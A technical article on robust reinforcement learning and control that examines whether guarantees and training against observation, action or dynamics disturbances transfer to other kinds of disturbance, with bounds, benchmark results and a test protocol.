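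A guarantee against state shifts can also cover a smaller sensor error if the dynamics are smooth. Suppose moving the state by a distance $d$ changes the next-state distribution by at most $Ld$, measured in the same Wasserstein distance as the guarantee. When the sensor shows $\hat s$ within $\epsilon$ of the true state $s$, the next true state follows a distribution within $L\epsilon$ of the nominal one for $\hat s$. The error in the next reading adds at most $\epsilon$, so a Wasserstein guarantee of radius $(1+L)\epsilon$ covers the sensor error. For $L=1.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this radius is again 0.105.

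The reward needs a separate correction, because the guarantee is calculated from the reward at the reading, while the agent earns the reward at the true state. If the reward changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, the engineer has to subtract $\ell\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from the guaranteed value. The guarantee must also allow the starting reading as a starting state. On the ring, with a distance of 1 between any two states, the correction is $1/0.01=100$. This cancels the nominal optimum's entire guarantee against state shifts, which agrees with that policy's true value of 0 under false readings.

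### Sensor errors in control theory

Control theory has long treated sensor errors and actuator errors as different problems. Its central notion here is input-to-state stability, which a controlled system has if the effect of its starting state dies out and the remaining deviation is at most some function of the disturbance's size that shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The linear example has this property for sensor errors, since $|x_t|\le0.5^t|x_0|+1.2\,\epsilon$.

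A controller can have this property for actuator errors and lose it for sensor errors. Take the system $x'=x^2+u$ and the policy $u=-y^2+0.5y$, which cancels the square. An actuator error $w$ gives $x'=0.5x+w$, so the deviation is eventually at most twice the largest error, however large that is. With a sensor error $n$ the cancellation is imperfect:

$$x'=(0.5-2n)\,x+0.5n-n^2$$

A constant error of $-0.3$ makes the factor in front of $x$ equal to 1.1, so the state grows without limit. The error in the command contains the term $-2xn$, which grows with the state, so no action adversary with a fixed maximum shift can cover this sensor's error.

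Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag prove results with a similar asymmetry in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization*. For a wide class of systems that some choice of commands can bring to rest, they construct controllers that are input-to-state stable with respect to actuator errors. They claim only that these controllers tolerate small amounts of observation noise.

One reason for caution is that some systems need a controller that switches abruptly. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a cat. At some position, the dog's decision must jump from left to right, and near that position a small sensor error can reverse the command. An adversary that reports the dog as left of the middle whenever it is on the right, and vice versa, can keep it going back and forth in front of the obstacle. A slight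 error in the dog's steps doesn't have this effect once it has clearly set off to one side.

The proofs are often separate as well. *Stabilization of port-Hamiltonian systems by nonlinear boundary control* (2018) studies a class of energy-based physical models controlled at the boundary. It proves stability when the controller's output is disturbed. For disturbances of the controller's input, it cites an earlier paper that assumed a special form of the system and a linear controller.

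Results on process disturbances are closer to the robust MDP. *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization* (2024) uses noisy measurements to design controllers that keep every system consistent with the data stable under actuator and process disturbances. In continuous time, extending such a guarantee to sensor error by treating the reading $y=x+n$ as the state requires a bound on how fast the error changes, because the reading follows $\dot y=Ay+Bu+(\dot n-An)$. A slowly drifting sensor satisfies this bound, but an attacker who can switch the reading at any instant does not.

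## How much of a guarantee survives the change of adversary: bounds and experiments

When no cover connects the certified adversary to the expected one, or the cover is too loose to be useful, an engineer can calculate the most value the policy could lose, then attack the policy to measure how much it does lose.

### The range of the value function

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the loss from disturbed dynamics and the loss from disturbed observations through the same property of the policy. They call it the value function range. It is the gap between the best and the worst state when nothing interferes:

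$$\Delta V=\max_s V^{\pi}(s)-\min_s V^{\pi}(s)$$

Let $\epsilon_P$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the nominal and the disturbed next-state distribution. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$ over all states. (Calculating this distance separately for each state, as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) does, shows where the policy is most sensitive.) The loss is the change in expected return from the starting distribution. Theorem 1 bounds it for disturbed dynamics and Theorem 2 for disturbed observations:

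$$\text{dynamics: }\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_P\,\Delta V\qquad\qquad\text{observations: }\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\,\Delta V+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\max|r|$$

The factor of 2 in the dynamics bound is unnecessary, because the proof in the appendix of the same paper ends with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. It runs as follows:

1. Write the Bellman equation of the policy under the nominal kernel $P$ and the disturbed kernel $\hat P$, and subtract one from the other.
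2. Average the difference over the states that the disturbed run visits, with discounting. The later differences cancel, and the loss equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$.
3. The differences between the two kernels add up to zero over $s'$, so subtracting a constant from $V^\pi$ doesn't change the sum. Subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest value. Every value then lies within $\Delta V/2$ of zero.
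4. The absolute differences between the kernels add up to at most $2\epsilon_P$, so the sum is at most $2\epsilon_P\cdot\Delta V/2=\epsilon_P\,\Delta V$.

With this correction, the terms containing $\Delta V$ have the same constant in both bounds. The observation bound has an extra reward term because a wrong action can change the immediate reward, whereas Theorem 1 assumes the reward function stays the same. If the reward depends only on the current state, the extra term disappears.

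Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards, with $\gamma=0.9$. Its value is 10 while it works, so $\Delta V=10$. If a bad floor breaks it with probability 0.01 per step, the true loss is about 0.83, the corrected bound is 0.9, and the bound with the factor of 2 is 1.8. Step 3 also works if the range covers only next states possible under either kernel. If the bad floor instead at worst sends the robot to states worth 0.5 less than the planned ones, the bound shrinks to 0.045.

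Ying and colleagues describe their observation bound as tighter than the one by Zhang and colleagues, which uses only the discount factor and the largest reward. The claim is true for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ of at least 0.5. For the robot that retries after a failure, the bound falls from 63.7 to about 9.5, which is still well above 1, the most the robot can lose in this task.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the new constant can instead be larger than the older one. At $\gamma=0.9$ and the widest possible range, the new constant is 200 and the older one 182. A two-state task shows that 182 is then too small, at least if total variation means the largest difference in probability. The agent earns 1 per step in a good state, but one wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where every reward is −1. If false readings cause the wrong action with probability 0.01, the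 agent's expected discounted return falls by 1.835, which exceeds $182\cdot0.01=1.82$ but not the new bound of 2.

Neither bound is useful for small errors that occur at every step, such as the cart's constant slip of 0.02, because the total variation distance is then 1. The expression in step 2 also gives a bound for this case. If moving the state by a distance $d$ changes $V^\pi$ by at most $L_V d$, and the disturbance moves the next-state distribution by at most $\epsilon$ in Wasserstein distance of order 1, the loss is at most $\gamma L_V\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $L_V=3$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 5.9, compared with a return of up to 100. A certificate needs a proven upper limit on $L_V$, and the slopes of a learned value network only estimate it.

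### A shared bound without an equivalence

The value function range depends only on the policy and the undisturbed MDP, so reducing it lowers both bounds. The other factors, $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_\pi$, are unrelated to each other. The robot that crosses the bridge without using its sensor has $\epsilon_\pi=0$ but a large range, because falling off is much worse than crossing, so it can still lose nearly all its return when the dynamics are disturbed.

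These are also only upper bounds on the loss. Two disturbances with the same bound can have very different effects, since one may occur in states where every action has the same result. A small bound on one loss therefore doesn't show that the other is small.

For a fixed policy, a sensor error that changes the action distribution in each state by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in total variation also changes each row of the induced kernel by at most $\epsilon_\pi$, because averaging over actions can't increase total variation distance. If the rewards match, a guarantee for every induced kernel whose rows lie within $\epsilon_\pi$ of the nominal ones therefore covers the sensor error. A guarantee against sensor errors doesn't in general cover changes in the dynamics, because a disturbance of the same size can lead to states that no action of the agent could reach.

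Ying and colleagues used the shared factor to design a training method that needs no adversary. It limits how bad the worst share of runs may be, which tends to raise the value of the worst states. They trained ten policies per method on five simulated robots, then changed the body mass on four of them and separately added noise to the observations. Their method did best under both kinds of disturbance on Swimmer and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It also got more reward on both robots without any disturbance (3,145 against 2,726 for the ordinary algorithm PPO on Hopper), so the test doesn't show whether its advantage under disturbance came from a smaller range of values or from a better policy overall.

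Two other methods in the comparison lost almost nothing under disturbance, which Ying and colleagues attribute to their small value ranges. One of them earned only 13 on the four-legged Ant, where the new method earned 3,515, so it had little reward to lose.

Ranking agents by the percentage of return they lose under attack can favor an agent with a lower return under attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an Ant agent trained purely for the worst case fell from 1,709 to 1,648 under the strongest of six observation attacks, a loss of about 4%. Another agent, trained against a milder adversary, lost 44%, falling from 5,024 to 2,825, but its return under its worst attack was still 70% higher than the first agent's. A transfer test should therefore report the return under attack as well as the drop.

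### Transfer tests before 2025

The early evidence comes mostly from papers that introduced a training method and tested it on a disturbance other than the one used in training. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues trained action-robust agents and tested them, without an adversary, on body masses absent from training. For each setting, they trained five agents with different random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. They compared these agents with DDPG, an ordinary algorithm for continuous actions, using the exploration noise that worked best for it.

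At $\alpha=0.1$, both the PR and the NR agents beat the baseline in most domains, on the original robot and when its masses were changed. Hopper is weaker evidence than the other robots, because Tessler and colleagues chose $\alpha$, the training ratio and the exploration noise by how well Hopper coped with changed masses, then reused these settings in the other domains. They suggest that the PR agent's failure at pole balancing (the InvertedPendulum task) may come from settings tuned on Hopper as well as from an adversary too strong for the task.

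The experimental results don't match the formal guarantees. An NR guarantee at $\alpha=0.1$ covers a cart that is 25% heavier, while a PR guarantee at the same $\alpha$ doesn't, yet PR agents did better than NR agents on Hopper. One reason may be that the adversary also helps the agent explore. PR agents beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, and they kept their advantage only when the adversary interfered during data collection. Part of the gain on changed masses may therefore come from better training in general, which no theorem about adversaries would predict.

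Other early tests used disturbances closer to those in training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained agents against adversarial forces and found that they coped better with changed mass and friction than ordinary agents did. Kuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that their state-conservative agents did better than ordinary ones when the physics of the simulated robots changed. Both studies disturbed the dynamics in training and in testing, so their results don't show what happens when the sensor fails.

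These papers also used different robots, disturbances and base algorithms, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Benchmarks from 2025 onwards try to fix this by running many methods on the same disturbances.

### Benchmarks that separate the disturbances

The 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues can disturb each part of the loop separately. It has an easy setting with random noise and a hard one in which an attacker chooses the disturbance. The attacker can disturb observations and actions, so comparing either with dynamics may mean comparing a worst case with an ordinary parameter change. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, lets users independently set the size and frequency of disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and physical conditions. Its observation noise affects the agent's readings of the hands and keys but not the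 fingering instructions, so it tests a sensor fault that leaves the goal unchanged.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It implemented 17 robust methods and six ordinary ones, trained each with five seeds, and ran every frozen policy for 20 episodes per disturbance. In the main grid of 220 disturbances, nearly all of them changes to physical properties such as gravity or motor strength, the robust methods scored higher on average than the ordinary ones. Their advantage shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference performance for each task.

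In a second grid of experiments, run only on the Hopper robot, the ranking of methods depended on the type of disturbance. Among methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, DR-SAC had the highest score under changed dynamics and delays. It varies gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. ATLA-SA-PPO had the highest score under both observation and action disturbances, although it trains only against an observation adversary. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the leader also changed with the disturbance.

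ATLA-SA-PPO's lead under altered actions may not be a transfer of robustness from one adversary to another, because the method differs from its competitors in more than its adversary. It trained for about 5 million steps, as did the simpler ATLA-PPO, while the other PPO methods trained for 2 million and those based on SAC for 1 million. Its policy is also a recurrent network with a memory of the last 100 steps, so it may detect a constant motor error and correct for it. Isolating the adversary's effect would require training an otherwise identical recurrent policy for the same number of steps without an adversary.

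The dynamics category doesn't match the formal dynamics adversary either. Three of its five tests change the strength of Hopper's motors, for example by multiplying all torques by 0.8. An NR adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ could have the same effect. The other two tests push the torso with 60 newtons and add noise to the state. No dynamics test in this grid searches for the worst case, whereas the observation and action tests each include two attacks that depend on the policy's behaviour.

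The observation attacks are also weak. The benchmark uses the MAD attack, which alters the reading to change the current action as much as possible, ignoring the long-run effect. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this attack lowered an ordinary agent's reward on the two-legged Walker2d only from 4,662 to 4,507. The learned attack by Sun and colleagues, which accounts for the rest of the run, lowered it to 336 under the same limit on changes to the readings. A ranking under the MAD attack may therefore change under a stronger one. The benchmark's version of the attack also requires a policy without memory, so the benchmark's result for the recurrent ATLA-SA-PPO may not be comparable with the others.

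Chen and colleagues also applied several disturbances at once to ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which both target observations. RORL was the strongest method that learns from a fixed dataset. Both methods kept less than half of their undisturbed score, and the combination was more harmful than any single disturbance in it. Changed dynamics was the most harmful single disturbance for both. On Hopper, the next worst was a delay, which reduced the score by about two thirds.

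In these results, policies with observation training can fail under other disturbances, but the disturbances differed greatly in size. In Pusher, the arm-pushing task of the combined test, the mass of the robot's links varied between 0.03 and 32 times its normal value, and joint damping varied by as much as a factor of 1,800. The sensor noise was an eighth of each reading's usual spread. It is hardly surprising that changed dynamics did more damage than sensor noise with these settings.

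### Smooth policies and changed dynamics

Many methods for handling sensor errors train the policy to act similarly at similar readings. Li and colleagues argue in an appendix that this smoothness need not protect the agent against changed dynamics. The agent reads state $s$ correctly and chooses its action before the disturbance changes the next state, so how the policy would have acted at neighbouring readings does not matter at that point. The agent has to respond afterwards, and a smooth policy may respond too weakly.

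A linear system shows how large the effect can be. The state follows $x'=0.9x+u+d$, where $d$ is an error in the dynamics, and the policy is $u=-K(x+n)$, where $n$ is the sensor error. Both errors are at most 0.05 in magnitude. With a smaller gain $K$, the action reacts less strongly to the reading, so the policy is smoother. The table gives the largest lasting deviation $|x|$ under each error. The last column gives the slope of the value function without either error, for the reward $-|x|$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

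| Gain $K$ | Sensor error only | Dynamics error only | Both | Slope of the value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 1 |

The smoothest policy ignores the sensor, so sensor errors can't affect it, but under a dynamics error it deviates ten times as far as the most reactive policy. Its value function is also the steepest, because it doesn't correct deviations and they last longer. In the Wasserstein bound, the slope of the value function determines how much value can be lost when the next state shifts. A smooth policy therefore helps against dynamics errors only if it also flattens the value function, and here it makes the value function steeper.

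The measured transfer is consistent with the argument. ATLA-SA-PPO penalizes different actions at nearby observations, RORL smooths both its policy and its value estimates, and both lost the most performance under changed dynamics. But the test doesn't include either method without its smoothing, and the disturbances differ in size, so it can't show whether smoothing helped a little, did nothing or made things worse. The six attacks in the main experiments by Li and colleagues all change observations, so they don't test the argument either.

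They claim only that smoothness gives no guarantee, and the linear system is enough to prove this. A particular smooth policy may still perform well under changed dynamics. To find out, an engineer has to test it and the same agent trained without smoothing on the same changed robot.

### Matching the budgets

A sensor error of 0.05 metres, a command shift of 0.05 and a position shift of 0.05 metres per step are not equally strong attacks, but they can be compared by their effect on the next state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the size of an uncertainty set in a similar way, by how far the nominal next-state distribution must move to match the disturbed one, based on distances between next states.

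Suppose the cart's velocity changes by 0.1 times the command, and the policy changes its command by 2 for each metre of error in the position reading. A sensor error of 0.05 metres then shifts the command by 0.1 and the next velocity by 0.01. Budgets of 0.05 metres for sensor error, 0.1 for command error and 0.01 for direct velocity error therefore match over one step. A direct position error of 0.01 metres is numerically as large as the velocity error, but no command can reproduce it in the same step, so the protocol should test it separately.

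The conversion from sensor error to next-state change depends on the policy. If a policy ignores its sensor, for example, sensor errors don't change the next state at all. Matching budgets separately for each policy would allow larger sensor errors for the less sensitive policies, which would cancel out their advantage. The engineer should therefore choose the budgets once, using an ordinary policy as a reference, and apply them to every policy in the comparison.

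Disturbances of the same measured distance can reduce a policy's performance by different amounts. When Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that acts on camera images and instructions, blurring changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Training methods are better compared at strengths where each disturbance reduces the reference policy's return by the same share, for example a quarter. For a formal guarantee, the budget has to come from the translation, for example as the smallest $\alpha$ that covers a given sensor error.

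Disturbances should also match in duration, because a policy with memory can correct a fixed sensor offset. If the observation test uses a fixed offset and the dynamics test draws a new disturbance at each step, a difference in results may come from timing. Similarly, if one test uses a worst-case attack and the other uses random noise, a difference in results may come from that mismatch.

Some disturbances are too strong to test whether robustness transfers. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* warns that certain attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to them, and that attacks of fixed strength tend to be either too destructive or too mild. Its method adjusts the strength to how critical each state is. A simpler check is to freeze the attack and train a new agent against it. If this agent also fails, the original test may not measure transfer and is worth repeating with a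 smaller attack budget.

### A test protocol

A full comparison has one row for each adversary used in training and one column for each used in testing. The off-diagonal cells measure how well robustness to one adversary transfers to another. In each of these cells, the engineer should first test the case where the formal translation is most likely to fail.

| Guarantee or training against | Test against | Case to try first |
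|---|---|---|
| Observations | Actions | A rare wrong action in a state where one mistake ends the run |
| Observations | Dynamics | A lasting sideways drift that needs a prompt correction |
| Actions | Observations | False readings that reverse the action, repeated throughout the run |
| Actions | Dynamics | A position error that no command can produce, or a lighter robot |
| Dynamics | Observations | False readings between states that need different actions |
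| Dynamics | Actions | A full reversal of the command, with a reward that depends on the executed action |

An engineer with one guarantee and one expected disturbance needs only one of these cells and its controls. An ordinary policy with the same base algorithm, network and number of training steps shows whether the robust training made a difference. A policy trained directly against the expected disturbance shows how much was achievable. Testing all three policies without any disturbance shows whether an apparent gain in robustness is only a policy that performs better in general, and the diagonal cell confirms that the robust training worked against the adversary it used.

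The test then runs as follows:

1. Write down the claim with its numbers: the policy version, the sets $B(s)$, $\alpha$ or $\mathcal P$, and the guaranteed value.
2. Freeze the policies and set the budgets with the reference policy, or take them from the formal translation.
3. Search for the worst disturbance within the budget. Include at least one learned attack that optimizes the return of the whole run.
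4. Choose the most damaging attack and run it on new episodes. The episodes from the search make the attack look stronger than it is, because the engineer selected it for its results on them.
5. Compare the result with the claim.

A formal guarantee sets a minimum expected return for one policy, so a single admissible attack that pushes the expected return below that minimum shows that the guarantee does not transfer to the new adversary. Experiments only estimate the expected return, so the measured average has to be far enough below the minimum to rule out chance. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, gives a 95% margin of 0.27 for 20 episodes, 0.12 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. With a guarantee of 0.8 and 100 episodes, the average has to fall below about 0.68.

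Evaluating a training method requires several agents, because results vary widely between seeds. For this reason, Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent. The claim that observation training helps against changed dynamics fails if observation-trained agents do no better than ordinary ones at the same budget. If the training has no effect, the probability that the observation-trained agent beats the ordinary one in all of five pairs is only 1/32.

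A test of a safety guarantee has to measure the safety event itself. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer under changed physics, two methods each succeeded in about 99.6% of runs, but one kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of runs and the other in none.

When an attack shows that a formal guarantee does not transfer, the recorded runs can help explain why. If the next states under attack occur with frequencies that no kernel in the certified set allows, the set was too small or the nominal kernel was wrong. If the frequencies fit but the return is still too low, the next thing to check is whether the rewards match. A cell with both disturbances at once is also worth running, because separate guarantees don't cover that case.
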